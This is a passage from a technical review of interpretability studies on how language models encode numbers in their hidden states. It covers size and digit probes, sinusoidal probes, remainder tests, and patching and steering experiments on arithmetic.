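How well a model can tell two numbers apart depends on how much their hidden states vary, as well as on how far apart they are. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) reanalyzed the Llama and Mistral data to measure how much each number's hidden state varied across the five sentences. This variation shrank as the numbers got larger, whereas in people and animals this kind of variation grows in proportion to the quantity. Along the main axis of size, the fitted trends imply that variation at 1,000 was between about a quarter and a little over half of the variation at 1.

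That is not nearly enough to offset logarithmic spacing, which makes the gap between 1,000 and 1,001 about 700 times smaller than the gap between 1 and 2. Five sentences also give only a rough estimate of variation, and much of that variation probably reflects context. The correlation between how common a number is in text and how much it varied across sentences was about 0.84. Cacioli suggests that this is because common numbers appear in more diverse contexts.

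Frequency may also explain the compression. A system with limited capacity does best if it devotes more of that capacity to common values, and small numbers are far more common than large ones. To test this link, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted how often each integer from 0 to 10,000 appeared in four training corpora and measured how quickly frequency fell with size (*Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, ICML 2026). They then used PCA to estimate how compressed the number line was in nine models trained on those corpora.

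The number line was less compressed in models whose training corpora had relatively more large integers, and models with less compressed lines were better at comparing numbers. Both findings are correlations, as the researchers point out, and the four corpora provide only four frequency patterns. The models could also differ in other ways that affect both compression and accuracy. If the link is causal, coarse resolution at large sizes would partly reflect the training data, and different data could improve it.

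### Reading size across notations and in ordinary text

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) extended the approach of Zhu and colleagues to seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each problem, the model had to pick the larger of two numbers, one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². The numbers had 2 to 9 digits before any decimals. Linear probes predicted each number's base-2 logarithm from the hidden state at its last token.

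At its best layer, the probe for Mistral-7B had a median relative error of about 2.3%. For 48,213,975, an error of that size in either direction gives a range of 47.1 to 49.3 million, which fixes the first digit and leaves three options for the second. This accuracy depended on a narrow set of prompts. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A probe trained on both had an R² above 0.998, so size can be read accurately from both notations, but the best direction for one works poorly for the other.

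The researchers next used the predicted sizes to decide which number in each pair was larger. Accuracy fell when the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and it was no better than chance when they were within about 15%. Mistral's median error would suggest much finer resolution, but a median doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are, and each comparison combines the errors of two predictions.

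A different probe, which read the last token of the whole question and directly predicted which number was larger, did better. Its accuracy was 93.5% to 98.9%, depending on the model. For four of the seven models, it was also much more reliable on close pairs. Yuchi and colleagues infer that those models compare the numbers internally, using more than the two rough sizes that the first probes could extract. The finer information could come from the digits, but these probes don't show whether it does.

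The models' written answers were far worse, correct only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always chose the second number, apparently because of where the correct answer appeared in the prompt's example. Models whose probes were more accurate in the first three layers also tended to answer better. But the later layers contained enough information to get most of these questions right, so a lack of precision there can't explain most of the wrong answers.

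A number's size is much harder to read from hidden states when the number appears in ordinary text. Yuchi and colleagues fitted a probe to numbers in scientific papers, and its median error rose to about 19% in Mistral-7B, with an R² of 0.51. For 48,213,975, an error of that size means an estimate as low as about 40 million or as high as about 57 million. They suggest that models may represent size along a different direction for each role a number plays in real documents, such as a date or a measurement.

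Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tried to predict only a number's power of ten, which is an easier target. They used numbers from web pages and three models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Their probes had an R² above 0.93 on training examples but only 0.54 to 0.69 on new ones. This gap shows that the probes overfitted, so more data might improve the predictions. When they averaged the hidden states for each power of ten, the averages spread over four or five dimensions without forming a clearly ordered line. The clear number line in the earlier studies may depend on putting every number into a few fixed sentences.

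One study, *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026), included much longer integers, both positive and negative, up to 10²⁰. However, it tested text-embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search and don't generate answers.

A linear fit to the raw values gave an R² of 0.95 to 1.00 for Voyage's model, 0.91 to 1.00 for OpenAI's and 0.48 to 0.99 for Google's, depending on the range of the integers. A high R² can still leave large errors. If the integers are spread evenly over the range, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of about 13% of the largest value, or more than 10¹⁹ when the range extends to 10²⁰. The direction of greatest variation mostly separated positive from negative numbers and never accounted for more than 44% of the variation. Davies and colleagues treat the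 rest as noise that obscures the numerical value, but some of it could be useful for recovering digits.

### Token count or size

In a model with one token per digit, each extra digit makes a number about ten times larger and one token longer, so either change could explain the decline that Zhu and colleagues measured across eight-digit numbers. If size causes the decline, large numbers should be just as hard to read precisely when they are written in a shorter form. If the number of tokens causes it, the problem is in combining information from many positions.

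Studies of small numbers provide only limited evidence about large ones. Llama 3 has a single token for most of Cacioli's 26 test values and could learn a vector for each, but it has to combine three tokens to represent 48,213,975. Logarithmic spacing doesn't require single tokens, since it also appeared in Mistral, which splits all 26 values into several tokens. But the longest of those values has four digits, and token count might have a noticeable effect only in longer numbers.

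*Number Representations in LLMs* shows that length alone can produce something that looks like a number line. In Pythia-2.8B, PCA arranged random letter strings almost as well as it arranged numbers, and with nearly the same compression (β was 0.53 for letter strings and 0.54 for numbers). The researchers assigned values to the letters at random, so the order mainly reflects the length of the strings. In GPT-2 Large, however, the letter strings were hardly in order. In every model, the main direction also accounted for more of the variation among numbers than among letter strings, so length doesn't explain the whole pattern.

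The number of digits in a number can affect its hidden state even when its token count stays the same. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested for sudden jumps in the distance between hidden states at 10 and 100, where numbers gain a digit. In all six models, numbers on opposite sides of these boundaries were farther apart than a logarithmic scale predicts, with almost no such effect at 150. The jumps appeared even in Llama 3, whose tokenizer gives both 99 and 100 a single token. A size probe may therefore be partly detecting the number of digits. In Cacioli's March study, digit count explained 8% to 15% of the variation in distances between numbers, compared with 55% to 63% for logarithmic size.

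Yuchi and colleagues come closest to separating a number's length from its size. In one version of their data, they added up to four random decimal digits to each number, which makes it longer without changing its size much. The models' written answers got worse with more digits and with larger numbers, but comparisons based on the probes' size readings did not.

This is expected if the relative error stays constant, as on a logarithmic scale. But the test is lenient, because the numbers in each pair started out with the same number of digits. If they were drawn at random, only about one pair in six would be within 15% of each other, so most comparisons would come out right even if the readings of long numbers were somewhat coarser. A stricter test would use the same digits at different sizes, such as 48,213,975 and 48.213975, and check how many digits a probe could recover from each.

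## How many digits can be read from one hidden state

Size probes can recover the first digit or two of a long number, but rarely more. Probes for the digits themselves, or for periodic features that determine them, do much better. From a single hidden state, they recover every digit of most numbers below 2,000. In a test on much longer numbers, they worked well up to about nine digits but quickly failed beyond that.

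### One circle for each digit

In October 2024, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, with no surrounding text, and saved the hidden states at each number's last token. Numbers above 999 take two tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. For each digit position, Levy and Geva trained a probe to predict where the digit falls on a circle of the ten digits. They used 1,800 numbers for training and the other 200 for testing.

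A reading counted as correct only if every digit was right. Accuracy averaged 91% for Llama and 92% for Mistral from the third layer onwards, or about 97% to 98% per digit if errors are independent. In Mistral's best layer, the probes read all 200 test numbers correctly. The first layers did worse because it takes attention a few layers to bring earlier digits to the last position.

Levy and Geva repeated the test in other bases. In base 2000, where each number is a single "digit" on one large circle, fewer than 1% of readings were correct. This is weak evidence on its own, because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for decimal digits. Smaller bases make a fairer comparison. In base 9, for example, neighbours are 40 degrees apart, so the circle is slightly easier to read than in base 10. Base 5 did better than most, but accuracy outside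 base 10 was still typically 20% or lower, so the hidden states do follow decimal digits.

The probes also worked on numbers written as words, though less reliably. Without further training, they correctly read up to 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on how a number is written.

These probes could also succeed on a periodic code, so none of this establishes that the models have a digit-wise one. On a circle with period 100, the numbers 30 to 39 lie between 108 and 140.4 degrees. A probe that rotates this circle by 16.2 degrees puts each of them within 16.2 degrees of the angle for a tens digit of 3, just inside the tolerance of 18 degrees. If there were very little noise, circles with periods 10, 100 and 1,000 would be enough to read the last three digits.

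*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found that this kind of ambiguity is common in sums and products of two-digit numbers. The researchers fitted shapes such as circles and helices to the hidden states for one quantity, then removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. By their criterion, 81% of 1,330 shapes came from a related quantity rather than the one they were studying.

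The range of numbers also limits what the circular probes can show about long numbers. In numbers below 2,000, the thousands digit is either 1 or missing, so a probe only has to recover three digits and detect whether there is a fourth.

### A probe built from waves

The sine-wave probe in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* takes a different approach to the single-token numbers 0 to 999. A model has only one input vector for each of these tokens. An ordinary classifier would learn a separate output for each number, so it could never recognize a number that was missing from its training set. The sine-wave probe avoids this by using a fixed table that lists, for each integer i, the values of sine and cosine waves at many frequencies. If sᵢ is the row for integer i and x is the vector the probe has to read, the score for i is

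score(i) = (W_out sᵢ) · (W_in x).

The probe learns the two matrices, W_in and W_out, which map the token's vector and the waves into a shared 100-dimensional space. It outputs the integer with the highest score. It can identify numbers it was never trained on, because their waves can be computed from their values.

The researchers divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on other groups. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread only four tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and when the researchers shuffled the real vectors among the numbers, so the probe doesn't find this pattern in just any set of vectors.

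Earlier probes missed the pattern because they used regression, which has to combine all features into one estimate of the value. A wave that repeats every 10 adds little to that estimate because it barely helps show whether a number is close to 200 or to 700. The sinusoidal probe compares the whole pattern of waves with that of every candidate number, so it can use the short waves to distinguish neighbouring numbers.

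The type of probe also matters for hidden states after the input layer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested several probes on three-digit arithmetic in a Gemma model, which tokenizes each digit separately. Linear probes did poorly, while circular probes and classifiers read the digits with high accuracy in the deeper layers.

For single-token numbers, a near-perfect score shows that the vectors follow a regular pattern. It doesn't measure how many digits a vector can hold, because each token has its own vector, which identifies the number with or without a pattern. For example, the sinusoidal probe decodes numbers poorly from the vectors of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong when the operands were below 500.

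Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, applied the same kind of probe to later layers. (The study also appeared as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*.) They replaced the numbers in maths problems, recipes, dates and medical codes with random single-token ones, and tested the probes on 100 numbers kept out of training. Across six models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families, accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and most of the low scores came from the first or last layer. The researchers treat these scores as lower bounds because the probe adds errors.

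These readings were exact, whereas Yuchi and colleagues found a median error of 19% when they estimated the size of numbers in scientific papers. The models and texts differ, but a hidden state can represent a three-digit token exactly even in ordinary text.

### Remainders of numbers up to 999,999

Longer numbers are a harder test because attention must carry information from the earlier tokens to the last position. In April 2026, *Convergent Evolution* reported such a test on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its linear classifiers predicted a number's remainder after division by various moduli. The remainders for 10, 100 and 1,000 are the number's last one, two and three digits.

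The table shows these results and those for single-token numbers. A score of 0 means chance and 100 means perfect. For single-token numbers the probe read the input vectors, and for longer ones it read a middle layer's hidden state at the last token.

| Remainder after division by | Llama 3 8B, 0 to 999 | DeepSeek-V3, 0 to 999 | Llama 3 8B, up to 999,999 | All seven models, up to 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
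| 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 to 100.0 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 97.7 to 100.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 98.1 to 100.0 |
| 100 | – | – | 98.5 | 96.3 to 100.0 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 92.1 | 88.4 to 99.0 |
| 7 | −10.2 | 84.4 | −0.5 | −1.8 to 2.7 |

For the Llama models, the tokenizer could explain most of the scores for 1,000, which at first suggest that the last state combines digits from several tokens. If the researchers drew numbers evenly from the whole range, about 90% have six digits. Llama 3 splits a number such as 482139 into 482 · 139, so the last token already contains the last three digits. A probe could therefore score about 90 without any information from the first token, which is close to the three Llama models' scores of 88 to 92.

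The two GPT-2 models scored 98 and 99. These scores are better evidence that digits move from one token to the next, because GPT-2's tokenizer splits numbers irregularly and the last token may hold fewer than three digits. In Llama 3, a remainder after division by 10,000 would always require at least one digit from an earlier token. The paper also reports success with these remainders, but its table of results stops at 1,000.

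Probes for the remainder after division by 7 stayed at chance in all seven models. The same probe also fails on single-token numbers in Llama 3 8B, where each number has its own vector and no digits can be missing, because the vectors aren't arranged by that remainder. So although the remainder depends on every digit, a chance score doesn't show that the first token's digits are missing. In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, the score for single-token numbers rises to 84 for division by 7 and 92 for division by 9. Larger or newer models may therefore represent numbers more richly than the small ones in most probing studies.

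### Numbers of up to 18 digits

Štefánik and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Llama 3.2 1B. They took BBC news articles published after the model's training data ended and replaced the numbers with values between 10³ and 10¹⁸, each two to six tokens long. They then tried to read the values of all of a number's tokens from the hidden state at the last token.

The model splits the number 482,139,750,612,347,908 into 482 · 139 · 750 · 612 · 347 · 908. The hidden state at the last position receives 908 directly, but it can get information about 347 only through attention. The probe read the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy. Since 908 doesn't help predict 347 in a random number, this result shows much more clearly than the Llama remainders that one state can hold the exact values of two tokens, or up to six digits.

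Accuracy fell quickly in numbers longer than three tokens (10⁹ and above). It was close to zero for the fifth token before the last, which is 482 in the example. Random guessing among a thousand possible tokens would be right 0.1% of the time.

The number 48,213,975 takes up only three tokens in Llama 3, and the steep decline begins with longer numbers. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that an eight-digit number is too long for one hidden state, even in a model of this size.

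Three tokens may not be a general limit, for two reasons. First, the experiment used one of the smallest Llama 3 models, with about a billion parameters, and larger models have more directions in which to store earlier tokens. Second, the probe may have been trained on fewer examples of the tokens farthest from the end of the number, which it recovered least accurately. Every number in the test has a token just before the last, but only six-token numbers have one five places before it, so the examples would be uneven unless the researchers balanced the training set.

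### A conflicting reading of the same tokens

Štefánik and colleagues also tried TunedLens, a general method for interpreting hidden states. For each layer, it learns a simple transformation that approximates the model's final prediction from the state. To test whether a state also holds earlier tokens when those tokens are words, they used a thousand fairly common tokens from the news articles, matching the thousand number tokens.

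TunedLens found traces of earlier words, so storing recent tokens in the current state isn't unique to numbers. The effect seemed stronger and more accurate for numbers, but only when the researchers used the sinusoidal probe. TunedLens did far worse than that probe on number tokens. If they had used only TunedLens, they could have concluded that a number's earlier tokens barely reach its last position.

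The most likely explanation is that the two methods are trained to do different things. TunedLens learns to predict the model's output, which is rarely the same as the token the model has just read. The sinusoidal probe learns to recover number tokens and has a built-in pattern suited to that task.

Differences in how a model encodes numbers at different stages may add to the gap. Štefánik and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B represent numbers with a small set of waves, while its input and output vectors use many. A method that translates states into the output format could easily fail to capture this difference, which may be why TunedLens did better on words than on numbers.

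### Lost, misread or never copied

The near-zero accuracy for distant tokens could mean that the last state has lost the information, that it holds the information in a form the probe can't read, or that the model never copied the information there. These explanations have very different consequences for arithmetic.

In the strictest sense, the information in a prompt can't be completely lost from the hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The state is a smooth function of the model's weights, and the proof uses this to show that, for any two prompts, the weights that give both exactly the same state have probability zero. Training starts from random weights, which avoid these exceptions, and the proof shows that ordinary training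 doesn't lead into them. The paper also reports billions of comparisons across six models, which found no two prompts with the same state.

The theorem implies that the state at 908 would be different if the first token of the example were 483 instead of 482. Rounding the weights to fewer bits can break this guarantee, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the difference. A difference in the sixth decimal place would be of little use to later layers, so "lost" can only mean that the difference is too small to use. A probe's failure is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

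The second explanation, that the probe is designed to detect the wrong pattern, has good precedents. The sinusoidal probe fails on OLMo 2 32B even though the model adds well, and TunedLens largely missed number tokens that another probe could decode. Here, though, the same kind of probe decodes the nearest token almost perfectly, so the model would have to store distant tokens in a different form from near ones. That is possible, since the first token of a long number has a different role from the last, but the experiment provides no direct evidence for it.

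The third explanation seems the most plausible. Packing all 18 digits into one state would rarely help a model predict the next word in a news article, because the word after a long number is often a unit or a noun, and a rough size is usually enough to predict it. If a later prediction depends on the exact digits, attention can still retrieve them from the number's own tokens. The TunedLens result for words also fits this explanation, because it suggests that a state generally carries traces of recent tokens, whether or not they are part of a number.

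The recovery method that Nikolaou and colleagues developed also needs the states at every position. It reconstructs a prompt one token at a time, trying candidates at each position until one produces the observed state. They write that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. A model doesn't have to solve that harder problem, because its attention also has access to the earlier positions.

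If this third explanation is right, poor readings from the last token are weak evidence of how precisely the model represents the number as a whole. They would matter for arithmetic only if the model calculated from that one state, and the single patching example from Mistral-7B suggests that it doesn't.

### Tokens, digits and size

The decline could depend on the number of tokens or the number of digits, and the difference matters for models with different tokenizers. In Llama 3, three tokens hold up to nine digits. A model with one token per digit would start to have trouble after three or four digits if the limit is about three tokens, but could hold nine if the limit is about nine digits.

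The available experiments don't separate these possibilities. Levy and Geva's perfect readings from Mistral show that a state can hold the digit two tokens back, which fits either limit. The thousands digit is three tokens back, but it is too easy to guess to distinguish between the limits. The jumps Cacioli found in Llama 3 at 10 and 100 show that an extra digit can matter without an extra token.

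A limit in tokens would also fit the finding that the models Zhu and colleagues tested in early 2024 became much worse at addition at six digits. In a model with one token per digit, the first digit of a six-digit number is five tokens before its last, the distance at which readings failed in Llama 3.2 1B. This may be a coincidence, since the models Zhu and colleagues tested were larger and could have taken each digit directly from its own token.

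Distance in tokens might also partly explain why the size estimates Zhu and colleagues read from the model became less accurate across eight-digit numbers. To get within 1% of the true value, a probe mainly needs the first two digits. At the second digit, these are the current token and the one before it, but by the eighth they are six and seven tokens back. The exact leading digits could be harder to read from farther away, which would make the estimates worse even if the model doesn't represent large values more coarsely than small ones.

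A hidden state retains a number's rough size across more tokens than it retains the exact digits. The size probes of Yuchi and colleagues also read only the last token of each number. Mistral-7B makes each digit a separate token, yet the probes' median error on that model was just a few percent. Size probes recover only the first digit or two of a number, while the sinusoidal probe recovers the last tokens but misses the first.

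If the same holds within a single model, the state at the end of a very long number would contain the number's approximate size and its last several digits, but little about the digits in between. For the 18-digit example, a size reading might give the first one or two digits and the sinusoidal probe the last six to nine, leaving seven to eleven unread. A generalized helix produces the same gap, but here the cause would be the distance between tokens. In Llama 3, the gap should appear only in numbers longer than about nine digits, so it can't easily explain wrong middle digits in sums of shorter numbers.

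## Which number codes the model computes with

Only interventions can test the second link of the precision hypothesis, that a model computes from blurred states. Researchers have changed the states at single digits, the direction for size, the digit circles and the helix during a calculation. For short numbers, exact answers depend mostly on digits and periodic features, while the direction for size affects answers only loosely.

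### Replacing the state at one digit

Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the sum 5678 + 1234 and patched the model's state at each of the four digits of 5678 in turn. They took the replacement states from a run with 9999 in place of 5678.

| State replaced | Answer | Sum with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| At the 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| At the 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
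| At the 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| At the 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

Each replacement changed the answer by exactly as much as changing one digit would. The state copied in at the 8 also encodes the total 9999, so the model would have answered 11233 if it had taken the operand's value from that total. If it had combined the total with the separate digits, the answer would probably have been somewhere in between. The model doesn't add with the total at the end of the number, so that total could be off by 1% or more without affecting this sum.

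An operand's value can also be decoded from the activations at the words that follow it, but patching those activations had almost no effect on the answer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model stores the value at most positions without using it there.

There are two reasons for caution. In early layers, patching the last digit of an operand changed the answer more than expected, and the researchers don't know why. The test also reveals little about what happens after information about the digits moves to other tokens. Patching the number tokens mattered before layer 14, and patching the last token of the prompt mattered after layer 20. Between those layers, the model could still combine the digits into a total at the last token.

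### Steering along the direction for size

Zhu and colleagues trained probes at the last token to predict the size of the model's answer. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden state at six consecutive layers, for every token the model generated. This raised the answer in up to 73% of 1,000 four-digit problems, with the best results at layers 14 to 19. Subtracting the direction lowered the answer about as often.

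Any larger number counted as a success, so the 73% does not measure exactness. In one example, steering changed the answer to 2936 + 3519 from 6455 to 12515. The same steering produced gibberish at layers 0 to 5 and changed nothing at layers 25 to 30.

The researchers also tried to set the answer precisely, by shifting the state just enough to change the probe's reading to a chosen value. The model kept giving its original answer. They suggest that shifting the state in a straight line may move it out of the region the model can use. The shift may also have been too small to matter, because a small movement along a probe's direction can change its reading a lot. Under either explanation, the model doesn't simply take its answer from the state's position along this direction.

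A direction that encodes a number's size would have to be very precise to support exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. They then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line and taking the nearest number as the answer. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. On this range, an R² of 0.997 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 per number, which is too large for exact sums.

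The size of the models' errors also suggests that they don't add the approximate values that probes read. Zhu and colleagues added the operand values from their probes and compared the sums with the models' answers. The probe-based sums were rarely exact but stayed close to the true sums, except when the probes read late layers of the LLaMA-2 models. The models' answers were sometimes far off. If the models had added the same approximate values, their worst errors should have been about as small as those of the probe-based sums.

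### Flipping a digit on its circle

Levy and Geva changed the digit circles directly in Llama 3 8B. They used prompts such as "375 + 0 =", covering every number from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token. At layer 3, they removed the part of the number's state that the probe for one digit reads, then added it back in the opposite direction. The opposite point on a circle of ten digits is five steps away, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325.

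| Digit flipped | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" roughly means that the edited digit was within one step of its target. A comparable push along the direction for size gave the intended number less than 1% of the time, and a random replacement token would match it 0.1% of the time. The exact results are therefore good evidence that the model uses the circles. The close results are weaker evidence for the hundreds digit, because a random number from 0 to 999 would be within 100 of the target up to a fifth of the time.

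Levy and Geva made the flipped part 19 times stronger, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, but the intervention still failed to produce the exact number in at least 85% of cases. They suggest that the state may hold other codes for the same number, or that some information leaves the token before layer 3.

A conflict between codes would be especially likely for the units digit, because changing it by five always switches the number between odd and even. If the model also has a period-2 feature and the intervention doesn't change it, that feature will not match the edited circle.

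The task was adding zero, which only requires the model to copy a number, so the flips don't show that it uses these circles to add.

### Replacing an operand with a fitted helix

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in addition problems with operands from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 possible problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

The method uses pairs of problems that differ only in the first operand, such as 23 + 45 and 61 + 45. The researchers ran the model on 61 + 45 but replaced its state at 61 with a reconstruction of its state at 23. They built the reconstruction from the fitted helix alone, which discards everything the nine terms don't capture. They then measured how much the model's score for 68, the answer to 23 + 45, went up. If the helix contains what the model uses, the reconstruction should raise that score about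 as much as substituting the real state at 23 does.

The table shows the increase for GPT-J at the best layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. "Circles only" is the helix without its line. The principal components are the nine directions along which the states vary most, and the polynomial is a smooth curve with nine terms.

| Task | Real state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
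|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the real state's effect, the circles alone 82%, and the polynomial only 37%. Removing the helix from the state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

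The period-100 circle goes around exactly once between 0 and 99, so a number's position on it also gives its rough size. In GPT-J, one of the circle's two components overlaps with the line. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much the model relies on a separate direction for size when it adds.

The helix did worse than the principal components at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The last result is surprising, since the answer is just a. On the other two tasks, the polynomial did about as well as the helix, which suggests that a number's size may matter more for multiplication and division than for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model probably uses additional structure for such tasks.

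They also found that the code changes at 100. For the numbers 0 to 99, the position along the main direction in GPT-J's states changes almost linearly with the number. For 0 to 360, which are still single tokens, it jumps sharply at 100. They infer that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space, so they studied only two-digit addition. A helix fitted to numbers below 100 may not describe three-digit numbers, let alone eight-digit ones such as 48,213,975.

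### From two operands to an answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J gets from the operands to the sum. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. In layers 14 to 18, feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately, combine them into a helix for a + b. Later blocks turn this helix into scores for possible answers.

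The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm because adding two angles is like moving a hand around a dial. They could not isolate the step that adds the angles. The helix for the sum fitted less well in Llama 3.1 8B, which may also use other methods.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was usually off by exactly ten, with 45.7% of these answers ten too low and 27.9% ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the last step, where the model's final scores tend to rise and fall with a period of ten, so numbers ten away from the right answer also get high scores. Missed carries don't seem to explain the errors, because answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry.

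On that account, the model could represent both operands well and still get the answer wrong. The evidence is modest, since finding no significant difference doesn't rule out carry errors. The helix experiments can't settle the question either, because they used only problems the model had solved.

Periodic features may be less important in newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) learned which directions of the hidden state matter for an answer. The researchers replaced the part of the state along those directions with the corresponding part from another problem, and counted how often the model wrote the other problem's full answer. They then repeated the test with only the directions that best matched periodic features. These recovered 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it, where 11 such directions were used. A small set of periodic features therefore captures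 less of what Gemma uses, but this doesn't mean that Gemma represents numbers less precisely.

### Separate groups of neurons for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked at the feed-forward blocks in more detail, using sums and differences of three-digit numbers, nearly all without carries. For each digit position, they picked out the neurons (single units in these blocks) whose activity best distinguished different calculations at that position. They then replaced the activity of the neurons for one position with those same neurons' activity in another problem.

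For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the model computes the units separately, copying the units group from the second problem into the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573. The table shows how often this kind of intervention changed only the intended digit of a sum.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
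| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models write a three-digit answer as a single token, so the output format doesn't require them to work digit by digit. The success rates are well short of 100%, and they are somewhat inflated because the researchers report results from the best cutoff for choosing each group. The groups are also large, with about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of them. The intervention worked least often on the middle digit in both Llama models but not in OLMo, so there is no consistent sign that the middle digit is special.

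In a separate experiment on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues introduced carries. They copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The copied units add up to 12, so a group that also handled the carry would produce 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The copied group changed the units digit but mostly didn't add the carry to the tens, which suggests that the model works out carries elsewhere.

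*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a different division of the work. According to a summary by Baeumel and colleagues, one path estimates the rough size of the answer and another determines its last digit. A reader's review of the paper describes a feature that responds when one input ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

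The two paths together are enough to add two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, the last digit has to be 5, so the candidates are 85, 95, 105 and so on. Any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is closer to 95 than to the other candidates. *Close enough?* describes a similar split in the GPT-2-XL model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned, where the feed-forward blocks approximate the size and the attention layers handle remainders.

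Two such paths would not be enough for long numbers, because a last digit and a rough size do not determine the middle digits of an eight-digit sum. A generalized helix does not determine them either. A model that adds eight-digit numbers correctly must therefore use something more, such as the separate digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found. Claude's two paths are not evidence that it guesses the middle digits of longer sums.

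### Steering wrong answers toward the right ones

The experiments so far show which number codes models use when they calculate correctly. Štefánik and colleagues studied wrong answers, using problems whose results lie between 0 and 999. They trained sinusoidal probes to read the correct result from the hidden state after prompts such as "The result of 12 × 34 is".

In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes found the correct result less often when the model's answer was wrong. Štefánik and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy depends on how well the model maintains the wave pattern. But the probes could miss the correct result either because the model blurred the right number or because it calculated a wrong number and represented it clearly, and a miss doesn't show which happened.

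In many other cases, a probe did find the correct result even though the model gave a wrong answer.

| Operation | Model's accuracy | Wrong answers where a probe found the correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% |

These figures suggest that some errors arise late, after the model has found the answer. They probably overstate how often this happens, because a reading from any one layer was enough to count. The researchers also trained the probes on correct results, so a probe could have done part of the calculation itself.

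The readings also pointed to layers where a correct result often disappeared, so Štefánik and colleagues removed the three worst layers one at a time, separately for multiplication and division. In multiplication, removing layer 4 raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, but the other two removals didn't help. In division, all three removals helped, cutting errors by 27% to 64%. A layer can damage a correct result even if the operands are represented precisely, so these results support a fault in processing at least as much as a fault in representation.

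Their most direct intervention was steering. For each integer from 0 to 999, they constructed a vector that the probe would decode as that number. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they blended the vector for the correct answer into the model's hidden state. Across three models, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors.

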